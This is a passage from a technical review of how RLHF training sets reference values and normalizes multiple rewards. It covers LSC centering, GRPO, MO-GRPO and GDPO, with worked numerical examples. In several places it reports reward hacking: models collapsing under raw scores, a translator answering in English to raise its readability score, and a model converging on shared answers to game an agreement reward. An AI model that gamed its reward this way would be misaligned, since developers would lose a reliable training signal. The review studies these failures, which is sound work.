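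The best-of-k result is the cleaner evidence for the aggregation rule, but its measure of success also uses a reference value. A response counted as a win if T5-XXL scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. This criterion closely matches what the transformed sum was designed to achieve in that experiment, where both references were estimates of the median. A weighted sum may prefer a response far above the helpfulness median but just below the harmlessness median, which counts as a loss, to one slightly above both, which counts as a win. Whether that preference is a mistake depends on how much the shortfall in harmlessness matters.

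The medians also determine how hard it is to win. If the two scores were independent, a quarter of the starting model's own responses would win. Wang and colleagues found that the scores tended to move in opposite directions, which would lower that share to about 17% if the correlation were −0.5 and the distributions were bell-shaped. The measure can't distinguish between responses that clear both medians. With medians of (1, 0), P, M and Q would all count as wins, although they are quite different compromises. If the harmlessness median were 1.2, P would fail.

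The researchers checked other percentiles for single objectives and found consistent results. They report no such check for two objectives, where they also used T5-XXL as the only judge. T5-XXL was trained on the same labels as the reward models, so it can detect errors peculiar to those smaller networks but would tend to share errors caused by the labels. The PPO runs for two objectives also used only prompts from the helpfulness data, so they give limited evidence about requests designed to elicit harm.

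The comparison gives the baseline one advantage, because the researchers tuned its weights on the evaluation measure but did not report a similar search for the references. Better references might have increased the lead. But the experiment used only one fixed pair of references, so it can't show how sensitive the result is to them. Researchers could test this directly by training the same model with several harmlessness references, such as the 25th, 50th and 85th percentiles and the score of a refusal, and measuring both objectives separately each time.

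### Centering without the curve, and the curve without centering

In an ablation run only for helpfulness, Wang and colleagues tested each step of the LSC transformation without the other. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference to performance. Applying the log-sigmoid alone, which is equivalent to using a reference value of 0 for every prompt, did worse than the raw reward.

The first result is expected because centering doesn't change the KL-penalized optimum. Centering could have reduced noise in the training signal, but PPO already does something similar by comparing each response's reward with its critic's prediction. Once the critic has learned a prompt's typical score, subtracting that score beforehand adds little.

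We would expect the second result if the offsets differ between prompts. The table gives the difference in reward, after each transformation, between two responses that are always 2 points apart. It covers three different offsets, with the reference fixed at zero.

| Scores of the two responses | Difference in raw scores | Difference in log σ(r) | Difference in σ(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 and −4 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.016 |
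| −1 and 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 4 and 6 | 2 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The labelers' preference is equally strong in all three rows, but under the log-sigmoid, the pair in the first row gives a training signal more than 100 times as strong as the pair in the last row. The language model barely improves on prompts with high offsets, because the KL penalty outweighs the reward. For prompts with low offsets, the transformed reward is almost the same as the raw one, so it no longer protects against reward hacking. A developer can't correct both problems by changing the strength of the KL penalty, because the same strength applies to all prompts.

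Wang and colleagues also give a simpler explanation, that zero may have been too low or too high overall. Their ablation doesn't separate this from the effect of differing offsets, because replacing the original references with zero changes both their overall level and their variation across prompts. Using one constant equal to the average of the prompt-specific references would separate the two effects. If that constant worked as well as the original references, the offsets would matter less than the theory suggests.

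Using a fixed zero as the reference value should cause more trouble with two objectives, although nobody ran the ablation in that setting. If a prompt's helpfulness scores are around 5 and its safety scores are around −5, a small gain in safety counts about 150 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. For a prompt with the offsets reversed, helpfulness counts more by the same factor. The compromise between objectives would then vary from prompt to prompt for no good reason.

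Wang and colleagues had already written in the abstract of their 2023 workshop paper that their experiments underscore "the significance of proper reference values". The ablation supports this claim for one reward model, but for combinations of reward models the claim still depends mainly on the derivation.

### A sweep over thresholds with two reward models

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* comes closest to a sweep over references in a two-objective setting. It uses the same Anthropic data, with a constant threshold in place of a prompt-specific reference. In the runs already described, Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed the harmlessness score. In a second set, they transformed the helpfulness score and left harmlessness unchanged. The table gives the share of test-set comparisons that each model won against the plain-sum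 model, with harmlessness first and ties counted as half a win. As before, b is the penalty factor below the threshold and ρ is the curvature above it.

| Helpfulness threshold | Subtraction only | b = 1, ρ = 1 | b = 2, ρ = 1 | b = 3, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 49% / 55% | 50% / 48% | 56% / 49% | 58% / 41% |
| −3 | 60% / 52% | 58% / 43% | 61% / 24% | 51% / 57% |
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 40% / 59% | 49% / 56% | 65% / 34% |

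A higher threshold places more responses in the steep part of the curve, so it should generally raise helpfulness and lower harmlessness. With b = 1, raising the threshold from −5 to 0 did this, though helpfulness fell before it rose. With b = 3, the same change lowered helpfulness and raised harmlessness. The results for a threshold of −3 follow no clear pattern in any of the three transformed columns.

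In the subtraction-only column, a threshold of −3 produced a model that scored 60% for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness, even though subtraction alone leaves the optimum unchanged. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report almost the same scores, 61% and 52%, for their main setting, which suggests that neither sweep can reveal a moderate effect of the threshold.

How they chose the main setting adds to the doubt. They compared 24 combinations of threshold, penalty and curvature for harmlessness, and picked the one with the highest average of the two win rates on validation data. Excluding ties, that average was 64%, compared with 63% for the runner-up and 60% for subtracting 5 from every harmlessness score. All the runs used a KL weight of 0.2, so the comparison also doesn't control for how far each model moved from the starting model.

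The positive result with a fixed threshold of zero differs from the ablation, in which a fixed zero was harmful. Noise could explain the difference, but so could the shape of the curve. Between 5 points below zero and 5 points above, the slope of the log-sigmoid falls by a factor of about 150, while the slope of the utility-based curve falls by a factor of 12, from 2 to 0.17. A badly placed threshold therefore weakens the training signal much less with the utility-based curve.

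### Contrastive rewards

Later studies of response-based references use one reward model at a time, so they can show how a reference affects training but not how it changes the compromise between objectives. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, kept the reward linear and subtracted a reference from it. Before training, they drew one, three or five responses per prompt from the starting model and used the average score of those responses as the reference. They used Meta's open model Llama 7B and trained one reward model on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data.

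The table compares their method with ordinary PPO on this data. For the first two columns of results, GPT-4 judged responses to about 100 prompts per objective, and people decided the cases that GPT-4 called a tie or judged inconsistently. For the last column, the public reward model UltraRM scored responses to 500 prompts.

| Reference responses per prompt | Harmlessness: win / tie / loss (%) | Helpfulness: win / tie / loss (%) | Wins according to UltraRM (%) |
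|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.2 / 39.2 / 22.5 | 40.2 / 22.5 / 37.3 | 49.2 |
| 3 | 33.3 / 45.1 / 21.6 | 46.1 / 22.5 / 31.4 | 52.4 |
| 5 | 32.4 / 52.9 / 14.7 | 48.0 / 22.5 / 29.5 | 54.4 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that more reference responses generally help, because a single response gives a noisy estimate of what the starting model can do. On helpfulness, the margin of wins over losses rises from 2.9 to 18.5 points as references are added. The trend is uncertain, because with about 100 prompts each margin has a standard error of 7 to 9 points. The size of the improvement also varied by judge. PairRM, another public reward model, gave the method a win rate of 77.2% against ordinary PPO on the same data, although it was trained on the same dataset as UltraRM. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. Its main table gives 58.0% wins and 35.0% losses for helpfulness with five references, a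 margin of 23 points, and the percentages for a summarization task add up to 103.

In a separate test with Mistral-7B, another open model, the method reduced the success rate of attempts to elicit dangerous answers from 11.6% to 4.3%. The score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversational ability, barely changed (6.90 against 6.88).

An improvement from subtraction alone would be surprising, because the reference is fixed before training and doesn't change which policy is optimal. Lower variance in the training updates is a more plausible explanation than the one Shen and colleagues suggest, which is that subtraction reduces the influence of prompts on which the reward model is unreliable or the task is difficult. Subtraction can't do this directly, because taking a constant from all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the expected update for that prompt.

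The method also includes two changes of scale. Researchers often divide rewards by their running standard deviation during PPO. Shen and colleagues found that this slowed learning and removed it, so if the ordinary PPO runs kept it, part of the gain may have come from there. They also multiply the centered reward by

λ = running mean of the raw scores / running mean of the centered scores

This factor brings back the offset that centering removed. Suppose the raw scores average 2 and the centered scores average 0.5, so that λ is 4. If every raw score were 3 points higher, λ would be 10, and the reward would be 2.5 times as strong relative to the KL penalty. At the start of training the centered average is close to zero, so λ can be very large. If the raw average is negative and the centered average is positive, λ is negative, which would reward worse responses. An implementation may guard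 against this, but the scale still depends on an arbitrary zero. Using a separate factor for each of several reward models would make their relative weights depend on their offsets.

### Sigmoid rewards with a moving or fixed center

Fu and colleagues tested centering together with a curve. Their method, Preference as Reward, is the averaged win probability described earlier. By default, it uses ten reference responses per prompt from the starting model. In their first experiments, they trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. A single reward model supplied the scores, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the results.

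They compared centered and uncentered versions of the sigmoid and of tanh, a similar S-shaped curve. The centered versions consistently had higher win rates, which agrees with the ablation by Wang and colleagues and extends it to other curves. An uncentered sigmoid weakens the signal for prompts with very low or very high scores (see the last column of the table of offsets). Centering on the starting model's responses starts training near the steepest part of the curve for every prompt.

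Another of their curves, a sigmoid three times as steep as the standard one and shifted 3 points to the right, amounts to a reference that is too high. Its slope is 0.0004 for a response that only matches the reference, compared with 0.25 for the standard sigmoid. The language model had lower win rates early in training, and reward hacking followed later, after responses crossed the steep section. Because the researchers also included the steep curve without the shift, this is one of the few tests of a deliberately displaced reference. However, they describe the effect only through training curves and for one objective.

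Fu and colleagues also tested the LSC transformation, with the reference value at the 85th percentile. The table gives some of their results after one pass through the data. AlpacaEval is a set of general instructions, and its win rate here is against the starting model and corrected for length.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score | Average length on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
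| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| LSC, 85th percentile | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Centered sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

The LSC transformation prevented the near-total collapse seen with raw scores, but its AlpacaEval win rate ended slightly below that of the starting model. This doesn't show whether the curve or the reference was responsible, since the two methods differ in both. Their slopes also differ. If the 85th percentile is one point above a typical response's score, the LSC slope at the typical score is 0.73, about three times the sigmoid's maximum slope. The KL penalty was 0.005, roughly a quarter of the weakest penalty that Wang and colleagues used for transformed helpfulness rewards. A stronger penalty might have helped the LSC runs, as it did for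 raw scores when Fu and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.1. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would have been more informative.

Rescaling rewards by their minimum and maximum came within 4 points of the centered sigmoid on AlpacaEval, even though it is linear and uses no per-prompt reference value. This result also limits how much of the centered sigmoid's gain can be attributed to the reference value. Dividing by the range makes the reward smaller relative to the KL penalty, which may explain much of the rescaling method's success.

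In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared the centered sigmoid with raw scores on Anthropic's helpfulness data, using four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. With raw scores, three models showed reward hacking, and two of those collapsed completely. One of the two, Llama 3.1 8B, collapsed between roughly 2,600 and 4,200 steps, but its win rate stayed above 60% with the centered sigmoid. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, improved steadily with either reward. GPT-5-nano judged these runs. Two of the researchers also rated 200 pairs of responses from the Gemma2-2B runs with the centered sigmoid. Their ratings gave win rates of 70.0% and 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%.

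The benefit was smaller with an algorithm that has no critic, which fits their view that bounded rewards help mainly by keeping the critic stable. They also acknowledge that the method does little to raise the best win rate reached during training. It mostly keeps the language model near that level for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training before performance declines.

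## Experiments that use the current batch as the reference

In most of the experiments so far, researchers fixed the reference before training began. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that the DeepSeekMath project introduced in 2024, instead computes the reference from the current batch. The language model generates a group of responses to each prompt, and their average score is the reference value. This average replaces PPO's critic, so training is simpler and requires less computation.

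With r_g for the score of response g in a group of G responses, GRPO computes

A_g = ( r_g − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Researchers call A_g the advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect.

Subtracting the mean sets the zero. If r_g is a weighted sum of several reward models' scores, an offset in any of them raises every total in the group, and the group mean, by the same amount. It therefore cancels, whatever its size for that prompt. The developer needs no reference response and no prediction of the typical score. Subtraction also leaves the direction of training unchanged on average, as with any reference that is the same for all responses to a prompt. (The group mean includes the response's own score, which shrinks the average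 update by a factor of 1 − 1/G, but it does so equally for every reward model.)

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the totals for each prompt. If that standard deviation is 0.2 for one prompt and 4 for another, GRPO multiplies the differences between totals by 5 for the first prompt and by 0.25 for the second. A prompt whose responses have nearly equal totals then influences training as much as one whose responses have very unequal totals.

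Subtracting the group mean from the combined score removes the reward models' offsets only if that score is a sum. With a minimum or a product, the developer has to center each reward model's scores before combining them.

### Adding first or normalizing first

With several rewards R₁, R₂ and so on, a developer can add them and normalize the total, as GRPO does, or normalize each reward and add the results:

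add first: ( Σ Rᵢ − mean(Σ Rᵢ) ) / std(Σ Rᵢ)

normalize first: Σ ( Rᵢ − mean(Rᵢ) ) / std(Rᵢ)

Adding the rewards before normalizing subtracts the same total as normalizing each reward first, because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means. The two orders differ only in the divisor. Adding first divides all the rewards for a prompt by the same number, which changes the prompt's influence but not the balance between objectives. Normalizing first changes that balance because it divides each reward by its own standard deviation.

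Suppose a group consists of P, M and Q, with helpfulness and safety scores of (4, 1), (3, 1.8) and (2, 2.5). The table gives their advantages.

| Scores | Add first: P / M / Q | Normalize first: P / M / Q |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.14 / 0.16 / −1.30 | −0.03 / 0.05 / −0.03 |
| Safety + 3 | 1.14 / 0.16 / −1.30 | −0.03 / 0.05 / −0.03 |
| Safety × 3 | −1.27 / 0.10 / 1.17 | −0.03 / 0.05 / −0.03 |

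The offset has no effect in either column. Tripling the safety scores reverses the ranking if the developer adds the scores before normalizing, and changes nothing if the developer normalizes first. But normalizing first already changes the balance between helpfulness and safety in the top row. The standard deviation is 0.82 for helpfulness and 0.61 for safety, so a point of safety counts 1.33 times as much as a point of helpfulness. P and Q tie at almost exactly this factor.

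This factor depends on the other responses in the group. Adding the dangerous response D, which scores (3, −4), raises the standard deviation of the safety scores to 2.55, so a point of safety now counts 0.28 times as much as a point of helpfulness. The advantages become 1.68 for P, 0.58 for M, −0.56 for Q and −1.69 for D, so training now favors P, the least safe of the original three. The change in the group mean does not cause this, because it shifts P, M and Q equally.

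### Tests of separate normalization

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding rewards before normalizing them lets the reward with the largest variance dominate. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Normalizing each reward before adding makes both correlations 0.71.

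They also prove that their method gives the same ranking if someone multiplies any reward by a positive number and adds a constant, and that GRPO doesn't. This doesn't show that GRPO is sensitive to the zero, because their counterexample only multiplies the rewards, and the algebra above shows that adding a constant would have made no difference.

The main experiment compared three methods of training language models to translate English into Japanese or Chinese, with one reward for accuracy (the automatic measure BLEURT) and another for readability. The methods were GRPO; Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation; and MO-GRPO, which normalizes each reward before combining them. GPT-4o-mini then compared the translations with those of the model before training. The table gives the win rates, where 50% means no improvement.

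| Language and starting model | GRPO | No division | Normalize first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina 3B | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen2.5 3B | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Japanese, Llama 3.2 3B | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Chinese, Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Chinese, Llama 3.2 3B | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

All three methods subtract the group mean, so the differences in their results must come from how they scale the scores. With GRPO, the Llama model's Japanese readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model sometimes raised its readability score by answering in English. Across the types of text in the test data, the standard deviation of readability was about 2 to 3.5 times that of accuracy, so giving accuracy a fixed weight of about 3 might have had much the same effect as normalizing each score separately.

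The win rates should be interpreted with some caution, though. For the Qwen model in Japanese, separate normalization left accuracy at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the win rate was 88.8%. Without division, both scores matched the starting model's to two decimals, and the win rate was still 69.6%. The judge must have been responding to something that the two scores barely measure.

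Ichihara and colleagues also ran a simulation in which an algorithm chose among 50 options, each with a hidden value. Its three rewards were measurements of that value with random noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also fell slightly when the first rose. GRPO learned the less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while normalizing each reward separately allowed the algorithm to learn all three. Dividing by the standard deviation works well here because most of the spread is noise. In the group with D, the spread in safety was a real difference between dangerous and acceptable answers, and dividing by it made safety count for less. The standard deviation alone doesn't distinguish noise from real differences.

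Developers don't always want rewards to have equal influence. In an instruction-following experiment, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model for quality with a reward for staying close to the length of a reference answer. GRPO raised a Qwen model's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. When each reward was normalized separately, the scores barely moved from their starting values, ending at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for two conflicting rewards, but it is right only if both matter equally. They acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style.

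Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, arrive at nearly the same method while addressing a different problem. In an example with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, the first response fails both tests, and the second passes one test in one group and both in another. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the same pair of numbers whenever two responses have different total rewards. Normalizing each reward before adding them gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second group, so passing both tests has twice the effect of passing one. Without any division, the advantages are −0.5 and 0.5 in the first group and −1 and 1 in the second, which shows that GRPO loses the distinction by dividing by the standard deviation, not by subtracting the group mean.

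Another example in the paper doesn't work. Suppose two of three responses pass only the first test, and the third passes only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives no training signal. Liu and colleagues write that their method would give non-zero advantages. Each response's two normalized rewards are non-zero, but they are exact opposites, so they sum to zero.

As a final step, GDPO normalizes the summed advantages over the whole batch of prompts. Each group's advantages already average to zero, so this step changes only their overall scale. Without it, training occasionally failed to converge.

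In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples of calling software tools, with four responses per question. The reward for call correctness ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for following the required format was 0 or 1. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average results over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public test.

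| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

On the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO led GRPO by 1.7 points on accuracy and 0.6 on format. The version without division failed completely on format, which again must be an effect of scale, because it and GRPO give the two rewards the same relative weight within a group. When four responses are equally correct and differ only in format, division scales that difference up to full size. Without division, such groups probably contribute too little compared with groups where correctness varies by several points.

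In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models on competition mathematics, rewarding correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 29.4% accuracy and exceeded the length limit in 6.5% of responses. With GRPO, it reached 23.1% accuracy and exceeded the limit in 10.8%. Across three models and five tests, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, but higher accuracy in only 10.

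Dividing by the standard deviation may explain why length improved more consistently than accuracy. If a share p of the group passes a test, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half the responses pass. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct and 15 are short enough. The standard deviations are 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for length, so normalizing the rewards before adding them makes length count about twice as much as correctness. A short wrong answer then gets a higher advantage than a long correct one, although the two tie when the raw rewards are added. In the training curves for the smallest model, nearly all responses met the length limit after about 100 of 500 steps, so groups like this were probably common.

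Both experiments calculate rewards with fixed rules, and a reward of zero has a clear meaning, so neither involves an arbitrary offset. *GDPO* is therefore evidence about how to balance rewards during training, but not about whether a developer should use a different reference value.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, normalize two rewards separately before adding them when training without an answer key. Their models write seven solutions to each mathematics problem. The agreement reward is the share of the solutions with a usable answer that reach the same final answer, and the certainty reward measures the model's certainty about each word. In an appendix, they compare this method with adding the rewards before normalizing, using a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and the same prompts, optimizer and random seeds. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school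 mathematics problems, peaked at 73.0% with separate normalization and at 69.4% when the rewards were added first. Adding first also gave the certainty reward roughly ten times as much influence on the updates as the agreement reward.

This is a cleaner comparison of the two orders than the one in *GDPO*, which also adds the normalization over the batch, but each result comes from a single run. Joarder and colleagues write that both versions produce advantages with a standard deviation of about 1. However, with weights of 0.5 and uncorrelated rewards, separate normalization gives about 0.7, so the size of the updates may also have differed. Even with normalization, GSM8K accuracy fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260 when there was no additional penalty on sudden changes.

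### Moving and frozen references

The group mean changes as the language model improves, so a response with a score of 2 may be above average at the start of training and below average later. When rewards are summed, this does not affect the ideal result, because the reference cancels whether it moves or stays fixed. Subtracting the moving mean mainly reduces noise in the training signal. Dividing by a moving standard deviation, however, changes the balance between objectives during training.

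In one test, Ichihara and colleagues estimated the mean and standard deviation of each reward on translation data from 2021 and kept both fixed during training. Neither this version nor MO-GRPO showed reward hacking, and MO-GRPO did slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for each group. Because they fixed the mean and standard deviation together, we can't tell from this test which one accounts for the small difference.

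The main worry about fixed statistics is that different kinds of text have different averages. For the Llama model's Japanese translations, readability averaged 0.43 for news and 0.74 for social media, but the standard deviations were almost equal, at 0.21 and 0.23. The mismatch is therefore mainly in the reference value. Subtracting each group's own mean while keeping the standard deviations fixed would correct this, and would also prevent a single unusual response from changing the weights.

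Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, use frozen statistics in a model that answers medical questions for Alibaba. Their rewards range from Bradley–Terry models of correctness to simple formatting rules. Before reinforcement learning, they sample responses from the starting model on a validation set and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation s of each reward. Throughout training, they use

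normalized reward = clip( (r − μ) / s, −5, 5 )

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. Their reason is that the model changes quickly in the early stages of training. If the statistics change with it, the same response earns a different reward from one step to the next, and training may oscillate.

The method then adds the weighted rewards and trains with GRPO, which subtracts the group mean. This cancels the frozen means, except where clipping has changed a score, but the frozen standard deviations still determine how much each reward counts. The method therefore balances objectives through its choice of scale. Subtracting the group mean also removes offsets that vary between prompts, which a single frozen mean for each reward couldn't do.

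The frozen means do affect the rules that adjust the weights. Xu and colleagues first tried to make every reward contribute an equal share of the total. They defined a reward's share as its weighted average divided by the sum of all the weighted averages, so the shares depend on where each reward's zero is set. If two rewards have equal weights and average 0.5 and 0.1, their shares are 83% and 17%. If both zeros were one unit lower, the averages would be 1.5 and 1.1, and the shares would be 58% and 42%.

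Negative averages cause more trouble. With averages of 0.5 and −0.2, the shares are 167% and −67%. The rule then increases the weight of the second reward, which makes both its contribution and its share more negative. This can continue until the weight reaches its limit or the total becomes negative, at which point the rule allows no further updates. The normalized averages also start near zero, where small changes greatly affect the shares. Training with this rule oscillated, and some abilities collapsed. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the rule not accounting for some objectives being harder to learn than others, but its dependence on where zero is set may have contributed.

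The replacement increases a reward's weight when its normalized average is below a target. This requires a frozen reference, because scores centered on the group mean always average zero and can't be used to measure progress. With a frozen reference, a score of 1 always means one standard deviation above the starting model's average. The replacement also increases a reward's weight when the average "confidence" in that reward falls below 0.5. If the confidence is the sigmoid of a raw Bradley–Terry score, the score's arbitrary offset determines when this happens.

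In a blind evaluation on 100 difficult questions, physicians found 9 severe errors with the new weights and 21 with the equal-share rule. Both versions used frozen normalization, as did the ablations, which removed parts of the weighting rule one at a time. These results therefore do not show whether freezing the statistics helped.

Freezing the reference matters more if the developer applies a curve such as the LSC transformation. Suppose training raises a typical response 4 points above the starting model's average. With that average as the reference, the slope of the log-sigmoid at the typical response falls from 0.5 to 0.02, so still higher scores add little reward. With the group mean as the reference, the slope at an average response is always 0.5. The reward therefore never flattens out as training raises scores, and the transformation no longer limits reward hacking. It also no longer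 gives more weight to whichever objective is further below its standard, because the average response has the same slope on every objective.

### Groups without an acceptable response

Safety scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same advantages as scores of 4, 3 and 2, or of 2.01, 2.00 and 1.99. In each case the best response gets 1.22 and the worst gets −1.22. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes all information about whether any response is acceptable or whether the differences are large enough to matter.

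Using the current batch as the reference can still work for a single objective, since a model that produces only harmful responses should learn to prefer the least harmful. It becomes a problem when objectives compete. Suppose the responses in a group score 2 to 4 on helpfulness and −10 to −8 on safety, and zero marks an acceptable response on each. Normalizing each objective separately makes a point of safety count as much as a point of helpfulness. With the LSC transformation and references at zero, a point of safety would count about 21 times as much for a response in the middle of both ranges.

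Joarder and colleagues' agreement reward has a similar weakness, because it compares each answer only with the others in its group. If all seven answers agree, every response gets the highest reward and an advantage of zero, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. When the researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on this reward alone, GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.8% to 0.0% between steps 120 and 140. The model had learned to write long solutions that ended in the same answer.

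Developers can restore an absolute standard by checking it before they normalize. In their mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues wanted correctness to take priority over length. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7% and overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and overlong responses from 2.1% to 29.2%. The condition works because "correct" has a fixed meaning, whereas a threshold on a Bradley–Terry score would first need a reference value.

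The translation experiments compare an absolute standard (a large penalty for any output in the wrong language) with a change of scale (separate normalization). After GRPO training for translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese. Separate normalization reduced this to 5.6%, while keeping GRPO and adding the penalty reduced it to 1.2%. The penalty also raised the win rate from 33.2% to 71.5%, almost the same as the 71.7% from separate normalization alone. Using both gave a win rate of 74.0%.

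### Min–max normalization and the worst sample

Another common method is min–max normalization, which rescales each reward so that the worst response in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1:

( R − min R ) / ( max R − min R )

If the developer adds the normalized rewards, the zero cancels and only the range affects the ranking, as with the standard deviation. Multiplying them makes the ranking depend on the zero instead of the range. The zero is the worst sampled score on each objective. The table shows the products for the same group with and without D.

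| Group | P | M | Q | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, M, Q | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.27 | 0 × 1 = 0 | – |
| P, M, Q, D | 1 × 0.77 = 0.77 | 0.5 × 0.89 = 0.45 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |

Adding D lowers the zero for safety and switches the choice to P, as it did with a disagreement point at the worst scores, but this time the switch is from M. Adding D also switched the choice from M to P when the scores were normalized by the standard deviation and added, but the cause there was the scale. A developer can't tell from the switch alone whether to fix the zero or the scale.

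The product is also zero for any response that scores worst on one objective, however small the margin. If all the safety scores were within 0.01 points of one another, the least safe response would still get zero. A fixed reference, such as the score of a refusal, would avoid both problems, but responses that score below it would need to be handled separately.

### When responses or ratings come from different reward models

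The group mean removes offsets only if the same reward models score every response in the group. This condition can fail when a developer trains one language model for several populations of users. Suppose the model writes eight responses to a question, six for majority users and two for minority users, and each population has its own reward model. The majority's reward model scores three responses at 3 and three at 5. The minority's reward model scores its two responses at −7 and −5, perhaps only because its offset is lower.

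The mean of all eight scores is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 4.4. The majority's responses get advantages of 0.34 and 0.79, and the minority's get −1.91 and −1.46. Training therefore reinforces even the worse responses written for the majority and discourages even the better response written for the minority. The minority is affected more because the mean is closer to the majority's scores, 2.5 points from the majority's average and 7.5 from the minority's.

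If the prompt identifies the user's group, the mistaken shifts should largely cancel over many batches, but they add much more noise to the minority's training signal. Dividing by the standard deviation also shrinks differences within each group, because the standard deviation includes the gap between the two reward models. A 2-point difference within either group becomes 0.45, compared with 2 if the developer normalizes each group of users separately. Separate normalization removes both problems, but with only two responses it gives advantages of −1 and 1, however small the difference between their scores.

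A related difficulty arises when several scores for one response serve as a measure of disagreement. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, choose among candidate responses after training and want to avoid those that divide people. For a response with ratings R, they calculate

V = −(1/β) · log( average of exp(−βR) )

where β sets the degree of caution. V is never higher than the average rating, and the gap between them, which they call the risk premium, grows as the ratings spread out. Adding a constant to all the ratings raises V and the average equally, so the premium stays the same. Zou and colleagues count this as an advantage because reward models often have an arbitrary zero.

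If the reward models have different offsets, however, the premium counts the difference between the offsets as disagreement, as a standard deviation across models does. With β = 1, a 10-point difference alone gives a premium of 4.3. A developer can avoid this by first subtracting each model's average score over the candidates for the prompt, but the scale would still be undetermined. Doubling ratings of 2 and 4 triples the premium, from 0.43 to 1.33, so a fixed limit on the premium would exclude different responses depending on the scale of the ratings.

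## How published training recipes set the zero

The experiments so far come mostly from papers about reward design. Papers on how developers trained a chat assistant provide a different kind of evidence, because the developers had to choose a zero or a cut-off to get a working model. These papers report the choice and sometimes the reason for it. They rarely show whether the choice caused the result, since few developers retrain the same model with only the zero changed.

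### Human-written responses at zero

OpenAI's early projects set zero at the average score of human writing. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. After training a reward model on comparisons, they shifted its scores so that the posters' own summaries in the dataset averaged zero. Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* described the same step for InstructGPT, with labelers' demonstrations in place of the summaries.

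Subtracting the same number from every score can't correct offsets that differ between prompts. Suppose the human summaries of two posts score 5 and −1. Subtracting their average of 2 leaves scores of 3 and −3, which average zero but are still 6 points apart. A new summary that scores one point higher than the human one then gets 4 for the first post and −2 for the second.

This did little harm because both projects used a single reward model with a KL penalty, so each prompt's offset had no effect on the optimal policy. Both also started PPO's critic as a copy of the reward model, so the critic's early predictions probably reflected part of each prompt's offset.

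Stiennon and colleagues could have removed those offsets by subtracting the score of the human summary that came with each post. They did compare the two summaries of each post in their evaluation, where people preferred the smaller trained model's summary to the human one 61% of the time. Doing the same subtraction for InstructGPT would have required labelers to write many more demonstrations. They had written them for about 13,000 training prompts, but the 31,000 prompts used for reinforcement learning had no human labels. The researchers therefore set the average score to zero on one set of prompts and trained on another.

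### A fixed safety cut-off

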